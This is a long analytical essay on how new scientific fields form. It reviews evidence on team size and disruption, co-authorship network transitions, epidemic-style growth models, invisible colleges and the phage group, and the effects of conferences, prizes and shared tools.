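Lin and colleagues' defence of the original index also has problems. They compared papers with exactly 20, 30 or 40 references, which is cleaner than deleting some, and found that papers by teams, especially teams of ten or more, were more likely than single-author papers to be among the most developmental 5 per cent. But highly cited papers score further from zero in both directions, so papers by large teams could be more common at the disruptive end as well. Lin and colleagues also report no consistent link between the original index and the number of references, which is hard to believe given the *PNAS* comparison and the shuffled citations.

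The effect of team size on the original index may be tiny, whichever side is right about its direction. Petersen and colleagues controlled for references and citations in 7.8 million articles and found that moving from two authors to 25 raised the index by 0.09 standard deviations. Wu, Wang and Evans had ranked papers by percentile, and because most scores are bunched near zero, a tiny change in the index can move a paper far up or down the ranking.

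The prize-winning papers are safer evidence, but selection may explain their larger teams, and some discoveries need equipment that only large teams have. Huang and Xie say they do not estimate the effect of adding an author. The average of 6.45 authors is also sensitive to a few huge collaborations. With 468 Nobel papers in their benchmark, a single one with 500 authors would raise the average by about one.

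### Who is on the team

The mix of people in a team may matter more than their number, but Zheng and Hou's study of 14 million papers cannot show this. They conclude that "collaborative synergy" accounts for 75 to 85 per cent of the relationship between team composition and disruption. However, they infer synergy from how common each team size is in a discipline, on the theory that scientists choose the sizes that work well. Within a discipline, the synergy score therefore depends only on team size, so two physics papers with four authors each get the same score, however well or badly the authors worked together.

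Their measure of disruption is a variant of the original index that leaves out later papers citing the paper being scored together with only a few of its references. This should make it less sensitive to a stray shared citation, but a longer reference list still makes a large overlap more likely. They also count citations for only five years, the short window that Wu's group says favours large teams.

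Kamal and Baten (2025) found in *Beginner's Charm* that, across more than 29 million articles, teams with a larger share of beginners (authors who had never published before) had higher disruption scores. The usual disadvantage of large teams also shrank when many members were beginners. The correlation between the share of beginners and disruption rank is 0.11, so the share of beginners accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in rank.

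This study also uses the original index, so it may have the same bias if beginners write shorter reference lists. But Kamal and Baten also measure how unusual the combination of journals in a paper's reference list is, which does not depend on later citations. Teams with a high share of beginners made more unusual combinations, so the study's result is better supported than the one about synergy. It is mildly encouraging for a young field, since most of its recruits will be new.

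### From teams to fields

All these studies compare papers, whereas a funder has to compare uses of people's time. In Wu, Wang and Evans's data, ten-person teams were 50 per cent more likely than single authors to write a hit, but ten people who each write alone have ten chances. If hits are all that counts, the joint paper is worthwhile only if it takes each person less than 15 per cent of the time that a solo paper would. A field could therefore be better off with many small projects even if large teams have a real advantage per paper.

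Team size sets a minimum field size in one case, when a problem requires many people to work together. A field of five cannot solve a problem that needs ten people unless it gets outside help. This minimum applies only to that problem, and it is lower if co-authors from neighbouring fields will join for a single project. It cannot be inferred from the average team size in a subject, which reflects how people prefer to work as well as how many people the work requires.

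Some celebrated papers had one author. When Wu's group asked twenty scholars to name disruptive papers, their choices included Turing's 1937 paper on computability and Nash's 1951 paper on game theory. Both men built on work by others in their fields. The most cited reference in Turing's paper is Gödel's on undecidable propositions, and in Nash's it is von Neumann and Morgenstern's book on games. These cases show that one person can be enough for a discovery, but not how many others had to be working on the subject first.

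## Does a new field form when its authors become connected?

Publication records show who was working on a subject at any date and who wrote papers with whom. Several physicists have used these records to argue that a field forms at a definite moment, when joint papers link most of its authors to one another. If they are right, the number of authors at that moment is an obvious candidate for the minimum viable field size.

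### From separate cliques to one network

In a co-authorship network, each author is a point, and a link joins any two authors who have written a paper together. If twelve people work on a new subject in four laboratories, and the three members of each laboratory write a paper together, the network has twelve links that form four separate triangles, or cliques. Its largest connected cluster contains three people, a quarter of the field.

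Now someone in the first laboratory writes a paper with someone in the second. Two other pairs write papers that link the second laboratory to the third and the third to the fourth, and nobody takes part twice. These three links increase the largest cluster from a quarter of the field to all of it. A cluster that contains most of a network's members is called a giant component. Physicists call its sudden appearance percolation, by analogy with water that gets through porous rock once enough of the pores connect.

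The network is now a chain of cliques, and people at opposite ends are seven steps apart. If the first and fourth laboratories also write a paper together, the chain closes into a ring, and nobody is more than five steps from anyone else.

Lee, Goh and colleagues (2010), in *Complete trails of co-authorship network evolution*, followed this process month by month in the study of complex networks, which took off in 1998. They collected 5,008 papers that cited at least one of five pioneering works. Small clusters appeared first and then joined into a tree-like giant component. Long-range links later formed loops in it. A single four-author paper merged two large clusters in December 2003, and two papers closed the first large loop in March 2004. Links between separate clusters made up only 2.8 per cent of all new links. By the end of 2008, the giant component contained almost half of the 6,816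 authors.

Two quantities describe how connected a network is. If N authors share E links, the average degree, or number of co-authors per person, is

k = 2E/N,

because each link counts for the people at both ends. In the invented example, it rises from 2 to 2.5. The densification exponent α describes how the number of links grows with the number of authors:

E = A·N^α, and therefore k = 2A·N^(α−1),

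where A is a constant for each field. If α is 1, people have as many co-authors in a large field as in a small one. If α is 1.36, they have 28 per cent more each time the field doubles. Even then, each author is linked to a shrinking share of the field, because the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of links.

### Nine fields, nine sizes

Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009), in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, traced eight subjects from their beginnings. A giant component, meaning a connected group containing a large share of a field's authors, emerged in the successful ones but not in cold fusion. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, analysed nine fields, excluding cold fusion, and estimated how many authors each had when its giant component emerged. If a field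 with N authors has A × N^α co-author links, each author has an average of 2A × N^(α−1) co-authors. For string theory, A is 0.09, α is 1.36 and the critical size is 915 authors, which gives about 2.1 co-authors per person. A direct count gave 2.0.

Bettencourt and Kaiser's *General Critical Properties of the Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, an undated version of the same analysis, covers seven of these fields with the same numbers of papers and authors. The table gives its critical sizes alongside the 2015 ones.

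| Field | α | Authors at the transition (2015) | Authors at the transition (undated version) | Co-authors per person, formula (2015) | Co-authors per person, counted (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 influenza | 1.05 | 18 | – | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| Scrapie and prions | 1.12 | 61 | 60 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Cosmological inflation | 1.38 | 114 | 121 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.17 | 157 | – | 4.4 | 4.0 |
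| Quantum computing | 1.22 | 171 | 171 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Cosmic strings | 1.21 | 228 | 178 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| String theory | 1.36 | 915 | 79 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Nanotechnology | 1.36 | 1,460 | 5,605 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Sustainability science | 1.27 | 6,285 | 5,054 | 3.2 | 3.1 |

The largest critical size in the 2015 analysis is about 350 times the smallest, so no single number of authors marks the formation of a field. Theoretical subjects are not consistently smaller at the transition than experimental ones.

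Even the estimate for a particular field can be unreliable. String theory's critical size was 79 authors in one version and 915 in the other, and nanotechnology's fell by three quarters. One possible reason is that when α is close to 1 in the formula, the average number of co-authors hardly changes as a field grows, so a small error in the critical number of co-authors produces a large error in the critical size. Raising the critical number of co-authors by 10 per cent raises the critical size by 30 per cent for string theory, but more than doubles it for prions and increases it almost sevenfold for H5N1 influenza. The formula also predicts far too many co-authors for prions and influenza. Bettencourt and Kaiser warn that it tends to predict too few in small networks, but that does not explain these overestimates.

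The critical sizes are not minimum viable sizes, either, because they count everyone who has ever published on the subject, including people who have left. The 171 authors in quantum computing accumulated from 1967 on, so fewer were active at any one time. Important results also came before the transition. Alan Guth started the field of cosmological inflation with his 1981 proposal, before it reached its critical size of 114 authors.

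Most authors are also not connected at the transition itself. Bettencourt and Kaiser estimated from a fitted line that the largest cluster then contains a share of about 1.21 × N^−0.46 of the authors, where N is the number of authors. This gives about 2 per cent of 6,285 authors for sustainability science and a third of 18 authors for influenza, or about six people, who could all have written a single paper.

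The sizes differ, but Bettencourt and Kaiser argue that all nine fields go through the transition in the same way. They compare this to boiling. Water and helium boil at different temperatures, but certain quantities change at the same rate as each liquid approaches its boiling point. Critical exponents describe these rates. One set of exponents fits all nine fields reasonably well, and it suggests a network of dense cliques linked in a chain, as in the twelve-person example.

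The evidence for shared exponents is fairly weak. Most fields gave noisy data near the transition, and the two versions give different values for one exponent, which describes how much the sizes of the smaller clusters vary (0.13 ± 0.02 in the 2015 version and 0.35 ± 0.03 in the other). Even if the exponents are the same in every field, they only describe how fields become connected, and a funder can't use them to work out how many people a field needs.

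### Cold fusion

Cold fusion is supposed nuclear fusion in simple apparatus near room temperature. It became famous through experiments in Utah that other laboratories could not reliably repeat. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008), in *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, found 871 papers on the subject by 1,637 authors, more people than eight of the nine successful fields had at their transitions. Yet cold fusion's densification exponent was 0.99 ± 0.02, and no giant component formed, so the research remained a collection of small, separate efforts.

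This is good evidence that numbers alone do not make a connected field. Bettencourt and Kaiser attribute the failure to the lack of an experiment or concept that worked and that others could build on. Quantum computing supports their explanation. The field grew a little before 1994–95, but its co-authorship network began to get denser only after new algorithms showed what a quantum computer could do.

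But if shared results make people collaborate, the giant component is a consequence of success and may not help to cause it. Bettencourt and Kaiser suggest that postdoctoral researchers connect research groups by moving between institutions every few years. A field with a promising result can presumably attract more money and hire more postdocs, so its network would become connected even if the connections contributed nothing to the original result. Making cold-fusion researchers write papers together would also have produced a giant component, but cold fusion still would not have worked.

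It is also uncertain how well densification separates successful fields from failed ones. Cold fusion is the only failure in the comparison. The 2008 report found that authors in H5N1 influenza, like those in cold fusion, had not gained significantly more co-authors as the field grew. But the 2015 paper, which used a database of 86,885 papers rather than 604, counts influenza among the fields that went through the transition. *Scale-free identity* (2024) reports that economic sociology, social network analysis and Web science all became denser without forming a giant component. Bettencourt and Kaiser describe the transition as probably necessary for a breakthrough but not sufficient, since huge collections of unrelated patents or papers can go through it too.

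### Growth like an epidemic

*Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues, 2008) presents a related model of how fields gain members, in which an idea spreads like an infection. An earlier study, *The power of a good idea*, used the same approach to model the spread of Feynman diagrams, a method of calculation in physics, through the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union.

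The model divides N people into four groups: S could take up the idea, E are learning it, I are publishing on it, and R have stopped. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

- Active authors reach βSI/N new people a year, where β measures how often contact leads someone to take up the idea.
- Learners start publishing at a rate of κE a year, so training takes 1/κ years on average.
- Authors stop at a rate of γI a year, so they stay active for 1/γ years on average.

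At the start, when almost everyone is still available, each author recruits β people a year for 1/γ years. The average number of recruits per author is therefore

R₀ = β/γ.

If R₀ is above 1, one active author can be enough to start a field. If it is below 1, each generation of authors recruits a smaller one, and the field shrinks unless people keep arriving from outside. The threshold in this model is therefore a rate of recruitment rather than a number of people.

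Across six fields, estimates of R₀ range from about 1.9 for prions to 64 for cosmological inflation. Average training time ranges from 1.4 years for influenza to five years for inflation. A funder who looks for new authors two years after paying for a programme may therefore find few, even if recruitment is going well. The carbon nanotube field started with one active author and about 500 people in training, mostly scientists working on similar forms of carbon. A young field may depend more on scientists in related fields than on its own initial size.

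These estimates are not strong evidence about how fields grow. The model has five adjustable rates plus the initial group sizes, and with so many free parameters it is easy to fit a smooth growth curve. The figure of 64 is especially doubtful because the contact rate had little effect on the fit for inflation. All six fields survived, so the study also cannot show whether fields with a low R₀ die out.

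The same study compared the number of papers published each year with the number of new authors. In quantum computing, the two grew in proportion until about 1,000 people a year were joining. After that, a 1 per cent rise in new authors went with a 1.37 per cent rise in papers. Bettencourt and colleagues link this apparent threshold for increasing returns to the breakthroughs of the mid-1990s. The number of papers per new author can also rise without anyone becoming more productive, because established authors, who write many of the papers, accumulate.

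### Fifty topics in condensed matter physics

The nine fields were a small sample that researchers had chosen by hand. In *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, Citron and Way (2018) instead used an algorithm to sort 189,000 papers on condensed matter physics into 50 topics, based only on the words in titles and abstracts and not on who wrote them. For each topic, they measured the size of the largest cluster of connected authors and the average number of steps between its members. A rise followed by a fall in this distance indicated that a tree-like network had become dense.

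Of the 50 topics, 22 made the full transition and 17 remained tree-like. Citron and Way write that nine formed no giant component, but their appendix lists eleven, the number needed to reach 50. Three of the eleven were probably not coherent subjects, and another was a collection of review articles. Randomly chosen groups of papers behaved quite differently from the topics, so the transition does not appear in just any large set of papers.

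These topics also had no common critical size. Research on vortices in superconductors formed a dense network with 450 papers, while the thermodynamics network remained tree-like with 1,574.

The result for a topic also depended on the database. Research on the mechanical properties of materials formed no giant component in the original collection, which had 525 papers on the subject, but did in a commercial database with 2,345. Research on complex networks formed a dense network in the original collection, which had 2,677 papers on the topic, but no giant component in the commercial database, which had 731. Using either source alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about one of the topics.

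Citron and Way also tested what happens when links expire. The usual method connects two people permanently after one joint paper, so connected groups can merge but never split. When links expired after two, five or ten years without another joint paper, some transitions became much slower or disappeared. Quantum computing and magnetic materials still formed large components with a five-year limit. Transport measurements, which had a tree-like network under the usual method, broke into pieces.

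Lee and colleagues removed links after two years in their study of the complex networks field. The largest cluster survived throughout, with between a tenth and a fifth of the authors, but its membership changed quickly. Of the 1,195 people in it at the end of 2008, only 272 had belonged to it two years earlier. They also examined two older fields, fractal surface growth and self-organised criticality. In both, the largest cluster of recent links had less than 1 per cent of authors, down from a larger share, yet new people were still joining the field and the number of papers a year was steady. A field can therefore continue for years without a giant component of current collaborators.

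### Missing records can imitate a transition

A database that starts late can make an old network look new. *Evolution of the social network of scientific collaborations* (Barabási, Jeong and colleagues, 2001) demonstrated this with mathematics and neuroscience papers from 1991 to 1998. In any single year, the authors formed many isolated clusters. As papers from more years accumulated, a giant cluster appeared and eventually contained about 90 per cent of the neuroscientists. Neuroscience existed before the 1990s, but the database left out joint papers from before 1991, so people who had worked together for decades appeared unconnected until they published together again.

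Missing records can also make a network seem to become denser. Barabási and colleagues simulated a growing network of 1,000 authors in which the average distance between authors rose over time. When they recorded only authors who joined after a certain date, the distance appeared to fall. Citron and Way rely on a falling distance to identify a dense network, and their records begin in 1992, long after many of their topics began. Some of their 22 transitions may therefore partly reflect old connections gradually appearing in the records.

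The objection is weaker for cosmological inflation or complex networks, where the records start with the founding papers. But it still applies, because the coauthorship networks include only papers on the new subject. Two physicists who have written together for years on something else count as unconnected until they write a paper about inflation together.

### Habits of collaboration

The way people choose co-authors can determine whether a giant component forms, whatever the number of people. Guimerà, Uzzi and colleagues (2005), in *Team Assembly Mechanisms Determine Collaboration Network Structure and Team Performance*, built a model in which new teams form one after another. It has three parameters:

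- **m**, the number of people in each team
- **p**, the probability that a team member has worked in the field before
- **q**, the probability that an experienced member is chosen from the past co-authors of someone already in the team

People who stay inactive long enough leave the network. When p is low, most teams consist of newcomers and remain isolated. Above a critical value of p, a giant component emerges. The critical value is lower for large teams, which connect more people at once, and higher when people keep returning to the same partners. The model's three parameters do not include the total number of people, so in this model a field of any size can fail to connect if its members rarely work with anyone but their usual partners.

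Guimerà and colleagues compared the model with Broadway musicals and four sciences. The largest cluster contained 54 per cent of people in economics, 68 per cent in social psychology, 70 per cent on Broadway, 75 per cent in ecology and 92 per cent in astronomy. The model's predictions were within ten percentage points of all five figures. All the fields except astronomy were close to the critical line, where a modest change in habits could break up the largest cluster.

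The funder with ten salaries can therefore connect two existing groups by hiring one person who writes with both, whereas ten recruits who publish only with one another would add another isolated cluster.

The study also found that teams in more highly cited journals included more experienced people and fewer repeated partnerships in social psychology, economics and ecology. In social psychology and ecology, authors in those journals also formed larger connected clusters. The largest cluster contained 75 per cent of authors in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, but only 5 per cent in the less cited *Journal of Social Psychology*. The study found no such relationship in astronomy. Guimerà and colleagues suggest that well-connected teams can draw on more of the field's knowledge. But successful researchers also attract more collaborators, which could produce the same pattern.

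Different co-authorship habits also make fields hard to compare. A field in which everyone writes alone has no links, however much its members read and discuss each other's work. In a field of 100 authors, a single paper with 40 authors creates 780 links and a cluster containing 40 per cent of the field, even if the other 60 people have never worked with anyone. Lee and colleagues excluded papers with more than 20 authors, most of which came from large biology experiments.

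### How to test a young field

Someone who wanted to apply the test to a young field could proceed as follows:

1. **Define the field in at least two ways,** for example by keywords and by citations to its founding papers. Include preprints and conference papers if researchers publish their main results there.
2. **Identify the authors.** Two people with the same name create false links, while one person with two spellings hides real ones.
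3. **Build the network for each month or quarter** and record the number of authors, the number of links and the average degree.
4. **Estimate the densification exponent** as the slope of log E against log N, with its margin of error. A value of 1.05 ± 0.03 is too close to 1 to carry much weight.
5. **Track the clusters.** Record the share of authors in the largest one and the average distance between its members. Also add up the squared sizes of all the other clusters and divide by N. This number should peak at the transition, when several large clusters are about to merge.
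6. **Let links expire** after two and five years to see whether the giant component consists of current collaborators.
7. **Add earlier joint papers on other subjects.** If these already connect most of the authors, the new field has inherited its network.
8. **Remove papers one at a time.** In a field of a hundred people, the giant component may depend on a single large paper or one bridging author.
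9. **Compare the date of the transition with the dates of the field's main results.** If the results came first, the field did not need a giant component to produce them.

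## How do informal networks and conferences turn into fields?

A co-authorship network leaves out most of the contact between researchers. People exchange drafts, visit each other's laboratories and argue at meetings long before they write a paper together, if they ever do. Sociologists call such an informal network an invisible college, a phrase Robert Boyle used in the 1640s for a circle of natural philosophers. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price revived it in his 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science*.

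### Price's hundred colleagues

Price thought that science had grown too large for anyone to follow by reading, so researchers kept to a group small enough to know personally. They sent one another unpublished drafts and travelled round a circuit of research centres and summer schools. Within a few years, "everybody who is anybody has worked with everybody else" (quoted in Harvey, 2012, *Social Research Glossary*). Price put the largest workable group at about a hundred people.

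This number is sometimes useful in discussions of critical mass, but only as an upper limit on how many colleagues a person can keep up with, much like the upper critical mass in Kenna and Berche's model. It is not evidence that a group of twenty is too small. Price expected a field that outgrew the limit to split. Chubin's *Beyond Invisible Colleges* (1985) also quotes Price's warning that the colleges strengthen themselves, so fields and countries without a travelling circuit may fall behind.

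Price helped start the research that tested his idea. Crane (1989), in *How Scientists Communicate*, recalls a small conference that Price held in his office at Yale for several people who were beginning to study research communities, including Diana Crane herself, Nicholas Mullins, Susan Crawford and Gerald Zaltman. They did not yet know whether scientists in a specialty formed social groups or only read each other's papers.

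### Crane's two specialties

For her 1972 book *Invisible Colleges*, Crane studied 102 authors in finite group theory, a branch of mathematics, and 221 in rural sociology who researched how farmers adopt new methods. She combined their publication records with questionnaires to map who was in contact with whom. In both specialties she found separate groups of collaborators linked by a few very productive people, who also recruited many of the others and kept up contacts with neighbouring subjects.

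Crane then proposed that specialties have a life cycle. An interesting result attracts a few people who have little contact with one another. Some of them become productive leaders, who take on students and collaborators and set the problems that everyone works on. The specialty then grows fast. Later the main problems run out or lead to disputes, recruitment slows, and people leave.

The link between contact and growth is easiest to see in a formula. Suppose that each of N members recruits r newcomers a year while there are plenty of candidates, and that K people at most will ever join. The number of newcomers a year is then

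dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K).

This is the epidemic model of the previous section without the training period and the departures. If r is 0.4 and K is 200, a specialty gains about 4 people a year when it has 10 members, 20 when it has 100, and 7 when it has 180. Its size over time follows an S-shaped, or logistic, curve. If members recruit no one and newcomers find the subject on their own, roughly the same number should arrive every year, so the graph is a straight line. Crane expected logistic growth where researchers were in contact and linear growth where they were not.

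Like the epidemic model, this formula has no minimum size, and it is also hard to confirm. The sociologist Warren Hagstrom, whose review Chubin quotes, objected that straight lines or exponential curves fitted most of Crane's graphs just as well. Even a perfect logistic curve would not show that people talked to each other, because people can also join a specialty after reading its papers, and larger specialties publish more papers. Hagstrom added that weakly connected specialties might simply be very young or very old.

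Crane later called the model "highly speculative" and the data behind it very limited. The model describes change over time, but the surveys recorded each specialty at only one point in time.

Another of her studies, *La diffusion des innovations scientifiques* (Crane-Hervé and Lécuyer, 1969), tracked the variables that appeared in all publications on one sociological problem over 25 years. About a third of the innovations came when only 5 per cent of the eventual authors had published, which is eleven people if this was the same specialty of 221 rural sociologists. These early authors did not necessarily have better ideas than later ones, because almost any variable is new when hardly anyone has written on a subject. Still, if the figure of eleven is right, the specialty did not need dozens of members before it could produce innovations.

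### The phage group

The phage group, which helped to found molecular biology, is the best-known case of a field growing from an informal network. Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria. A single phage enters a bacterium and about 200 come out half an hour later, so researchers can follow heredity through many generations in a day.

Max Delbrück, a German physicist who had moved to the United States, began studying phages because he wanted to know what a gene was. He worked with the biologists Salvador Luria and Alfred Hershey. In 1943 Luria and Delbrück showed that bacteria become resistant to phages through chance mutations, not in response to the attack. The three later shared a Nobel Prize for this and other discoveries. The 1943 result came before the group had a course, a regular meeting or an agreed set of viruses.

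Until 1944, most workers used phages and bacteria they had isolated themselves, so nobody could tell whether two results differed because of the experiment or the virus. Delbrück then negotiated a "phage treaty", according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993), under which everyone would concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, that infect the same strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. The treaty cost almost nothing and let a handful of scattered people build on one another's results.

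In 1945 Delbrück began a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island where he and Luria already spent their summers. Mullins (1972) explains in *The development of a scientific specialty* that Delbrück saw he would not, under ordinary conditions, have enough students soon enough to keep up the momentum of the first discoveries. He was in effect worried about critical mass, so he trained other people's students and colleagues. The first course had an admission test in arithmetic and elementary calculus, which suited physicists, and the physicist Leo Szilard took the course in 1947. Maloy, in *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics*, stresses that participants learned experimental methods through hands-on practice.

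| Date | What the figure counts | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1943–44 | Main founders | 3 |
| 1947 | Participants in the first phage meeting, at Nashville | 8 |
| 1945–54 | Students on the first ten courses | about 130 |
| – | Those of the 130 who became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists | at least 30 |
| 1953 | Scientists at the Cold Spring Harbor symposium on viruses | 272 |
| 1945–70 | Students on all 26 courses | over 400 |
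| 1969 | Molecular biologists worldwide | slightly over 2,500 |

The figures for the courses and the Nashville meeting come from the National Academy of Sciences, and the symposium figure comes from Cobb (2013). The last figure is a conservative estimate from the annual report of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1969). The figures count different things, so they do not form a growth curve. Eight people came to Nashville, but others were working on phages elsewhere, and many of the 272 people at the symposium studied other kinds of virus.

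Mullins divided the group's history into four stages. It began as what he called a paradigm group, two or more people who had come to see a problem in the same way but might never have met. In the network stage, from about 1935 to 1945, members talked and worked together in pairs and threes. The group then became a cluster around Cold Spring Harbor and Delbrück's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology, with a name that outsiders recognised, its own customs and a steady supply of students. As students found posts elsewhere, the cluster dispersed and became a specialty, with regular training and jobs that no longer depended on personal ties.

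The only size Mullins gave for a cluster, in later work on American sociology summarised by Harvey, is three or more people with doctorates who reinforce each other's interests, plus some graduate students. Larger numbers came later. He also thought that a network was unlikely to develop further without a research breakthrough, and that most groups never affected science.

More than 40 per cent of the group were physicists. Membership changed quickly, and even most of the earliest members did not stay with phages. A steady inflow of people therefore kept the group going, as the epidemic model would suggest. The first ten courses brought in about three lasting recruits a year.

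It is less clear that the course caused those recruits to join the field. People who give up part of a summer to learn about phages are already interested, and the *Biographical Memoirs* entry says only that the course must have confirmed their interest. Measuring its effect would require knowing what similar people who did not attend went on to do.

Harvey objects that the phage group acquired its identity in retrospect, and that Mullins did not settle who belonged to it. Biochemists and X-ray crystallographers were also working on the same large molecules. *From plaques to pocks*, a 2026 history of methods in virus research, points out that doctors had known about phages for decades because researchers had tried them as treatments for dysentery, cholera and typhoid. Three people could start this field partly because many others had already learned how to grow and count phages.

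### Why some movements fail

In 1972 Mullins and the psychologist Belver Griffith compared the phage group with other close-knit groups in science. The most coherent ones had a recognised leader, a place where members could work together, and a fairly short period of intense activity. But Griffith and Mullins had picked groups known for their coherence. Plenty of forgotten groups may also have had a leader and a shared place to work, so the list doesn't explain why some groups succeeded.

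Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A General Theory of Scientific/Intellectual Movements*, included failures as well. They treat a new school of thought as a kind of social movement: an organised effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from established scholars. Such a movement, they argue, is more likely to emerge when people of high standing are dissatisfied with the prevailing ideas. It is more likely to succeed if it has

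- jobs, money, places to publish and prestige for its members;
- access to departments, laboratories, conferences and retreats where members can spend time with possible recruits;
- a way of presenting its ideas that appeals to what people in the field already care about.

By this account, a movement with a good idea and many sympathisers can still fail because its students cannot find posts, or because a rival already has everyone's attention. The conditions don't include a minimum number of people, and a dozen professors with doctoral students are in a far better position than a hundred enthusiasts with no jobs to offer.

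The phage group had most of these advantages. Delbrück was well connected among physicists, and Cold Spring Harbor supplied rooms and short-term funding. Erwin Schrödinger's book *What Is Life?* (1944) helped recruitment by presenting heredity as a problem worthy of a physicist.

Frickel goes further in the interview *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014). He says it is largely mistaken to believe that the best new ideas drive science, because ideas win when their champions organise support for them. Cold fusion is a problem for this view. It had public money and a distinguished champion, the chemist Martin Fleischmann, but it failed because its experiments were unreliable. Organisation cannot make an idea work, though it may decide which of several workable ideas prevails.

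The theory is also hard to test. Resources may help a movement succeed, but success also attracts resources, so finding that successful movements were well funded is weak evidence that funding caused their success. Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) criticises the theory for listing favourable conditions without explaining much about how they produce their effects. Frickel himself told Muehlhauser that case studies do not yield general knowledge, and that he would like someone to record movements systematically across many disciplines and decades.

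### Do meetings cause collaboration?

Historians cannot rerun the 1940s without the phage course, but economists have found ways to measure what a meeting does.

The annual meeting of the American Political Science Association draws close to 3,000 presenters from more than 700 institutions. In 2012 Hurricane Isaac forced the organisers to cancel it at the last minute. The programme was already complete, so it shows who would have met whom. Economists compared the later collaborations of the people on it with those of participants in earlier years, and subtracted any change over the same period at a similar conference that did take place. This difference-in-differences design removes both lasting differences between the conferences and trends that affected the whole discipline.

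The cancellation made a participant about 16 per cent less likely to write a paper with another participant. If 50 people in a thousand would normally have done so, that is eight fewer. Conferences that did take place made co-authorship networks less cliquish, which suggests that they mainly help people work with someone outside their own institution or circle. Such links can join separate clusters into a giant component. The same approach, applied to the downloads and citations of 29,142 conference papers, indicates that presenting a paper also helps it become known and sometimes improve.

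Small meetings resemble an invisible college more closely. At the Gordon Research Conferences, specialists in one subject spend about a week together. In *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery*, Chai and Freeman (2019) found that people who had never worked with another participant became more likely to do so after attending. People may attend because they already want to collaborate, so Chai and Freeman used both a difference-in-differences comparison and instrumental variables, which affect attendance but have no other connection with collaboration.

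*Like stars* (Baruffaldi and Poege, 2024) uses direct flights as such a variable. Scientists are more likely to attend a computer science conference if they can fly there directly, and airline routes have nothing to do with whether their ideas are useful to a particular company. When flights brought scientists and a company to the same conference, the company made more use of the scientists' knowledge. Most of this learning took place among the most prominent firms and scientists, so a conference may do less for unknown newcomers.

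Random assignment gives firmer evidence because people don't choose whom they meet. In an experiment at Harvard Medical School, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues randomly divided researchers who were interested in a medical imaging grant among 90-minute sessions, where they described their work and ideas to each other. Two people who had attended the same session were 75 per cent more likely to apply for a grant together than two who had attended different ones. All of them worked for the same university and its hospitals, so even people who work near each other may not know whom they could work with. But the probability that any two people applied together was still small after this increase. The experiment's 75 per cent figure also refers only to grant applications, which may not lead to discoveries.

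The meeting can also be online. RCSA (2025), an American science foundation, reports on conferences that its staff and two mathematicians studied before, during and after the pandemic. Placing people in the same discussion group had a similar effect on whether they formed a team at online conferences as at in-person ones. For a small, scattered field, online meetings are a cheap substitute for a series of conferences that people must travel to.

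These studies are good evidence that meetings cause some collaborations, and they support the idea that finding the right collaborator is a real obstacle in research. They don't show that meetings create fields. Political science, chemistry and medical imaging all existed before the meetings, and the researchers measured pairs, papers and companies. Meetings could also leave the total number of collaborations unchanged, if people who find a new co-author at a conference drop an old one.

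### Prizes and the growth of topics

Prizes offer a way to study whole topics, because they draw attention to a topic at a known date. Ching Jin, Yifang Ma and Brian Uzzi examined prizes and more than 11,000 topics in 19 disciplines in a 2021 paper, *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*. Prizes often go to topics that are already growing, so a simple before-and-after comparison would exaggerate their effect. The researchers therefore matched each prizewinning topic with others in the same discipline that had developed similarly up to the year of the prize.

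Five to ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics had produced 40 per cent more papers than the matched topics and received 33 per cent more citations. They had also attracted 37 per cent more newcomers and kept 55 per cent more of their existing researchers. Differences in funding did not explain the gap, which was wider when the prize was specific to a discipline, came with money or rewarded recent work.

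Matching gives weaker evidence of causation than a hurricane or a lottery, because it can only account for differences that appear in the records. A prize committee may recognise that a subject is about to grow quickly before its publication counts show it, in which case part of the growth would have happened without the prize. The results also tell us more about the size of a topic than about the productivity of its members. Papers and newcomers increased by almost the same percentage, as one would expect if the topic grew and its members kept working as before.

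### Cause or marker?

Conferences raise the same difficulty. A new annual meeting may help a field grow, or people may start one because the field has already grown large enough to support it. The phage group's summer course began when there were only a few phage workers and brought in people from other subjects, so it could have caused much of the field's later growth. The phage meetings began with eight people who mostly knew each other already. The meetings moved to Cold Spring Harbor in 1950 and eventually drew hundreds, and by then attendance largely reflected the field's success.

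A funder who wants a field to grow should therefore consider whom a venue brings in. A course that teaches outsiders a usable method adds people to the field, while a meeting of existing members can only improve the connections between them. Both need something worth teaching or discussing. Cold-fusion researchers, for example, have held international conferences since 1990, but their field has never grown substantially.

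## Do shared tools and model organisms start a field's growth?

The phage course could turn outsiders into colleagues because it taught them all a method and gave them the same seven viruses to use it on. Shared tools like these are the clearest reason to expect that a field needs a minimum size, but a single laboratory that shares its tools freely can largely remove that minimum.

### How a tool sets a minimum

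Suppose a tool costs F to build and is worth v to each laboratory that uses it. A field of N laboratories gains vN, so the tool is worth building only if N is greater than F/v.

If a hypothetical tool takes 60 months of work to build and saves each laboratory three months, at least 20 laboratories (60/3) must use it to save as much work as went into building it. If somebody else has already built the tool and gives it away, a new user spends only a few days, say a tenth of a month, getting a copy to work.

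| Laboratories | Months saved in total | Net gain if the field builds the tool | Net gain if someone gives it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | −45 | 14.5 |
| 20 | 60 | 0 | 58 |
| 40 | 120 | 60 | 116 |

When copies of the tool are free, even a single user gains on balance. One laboratory or its patron has still funded the 60 months, perhaps because it needed the tool badly enough for its own work.

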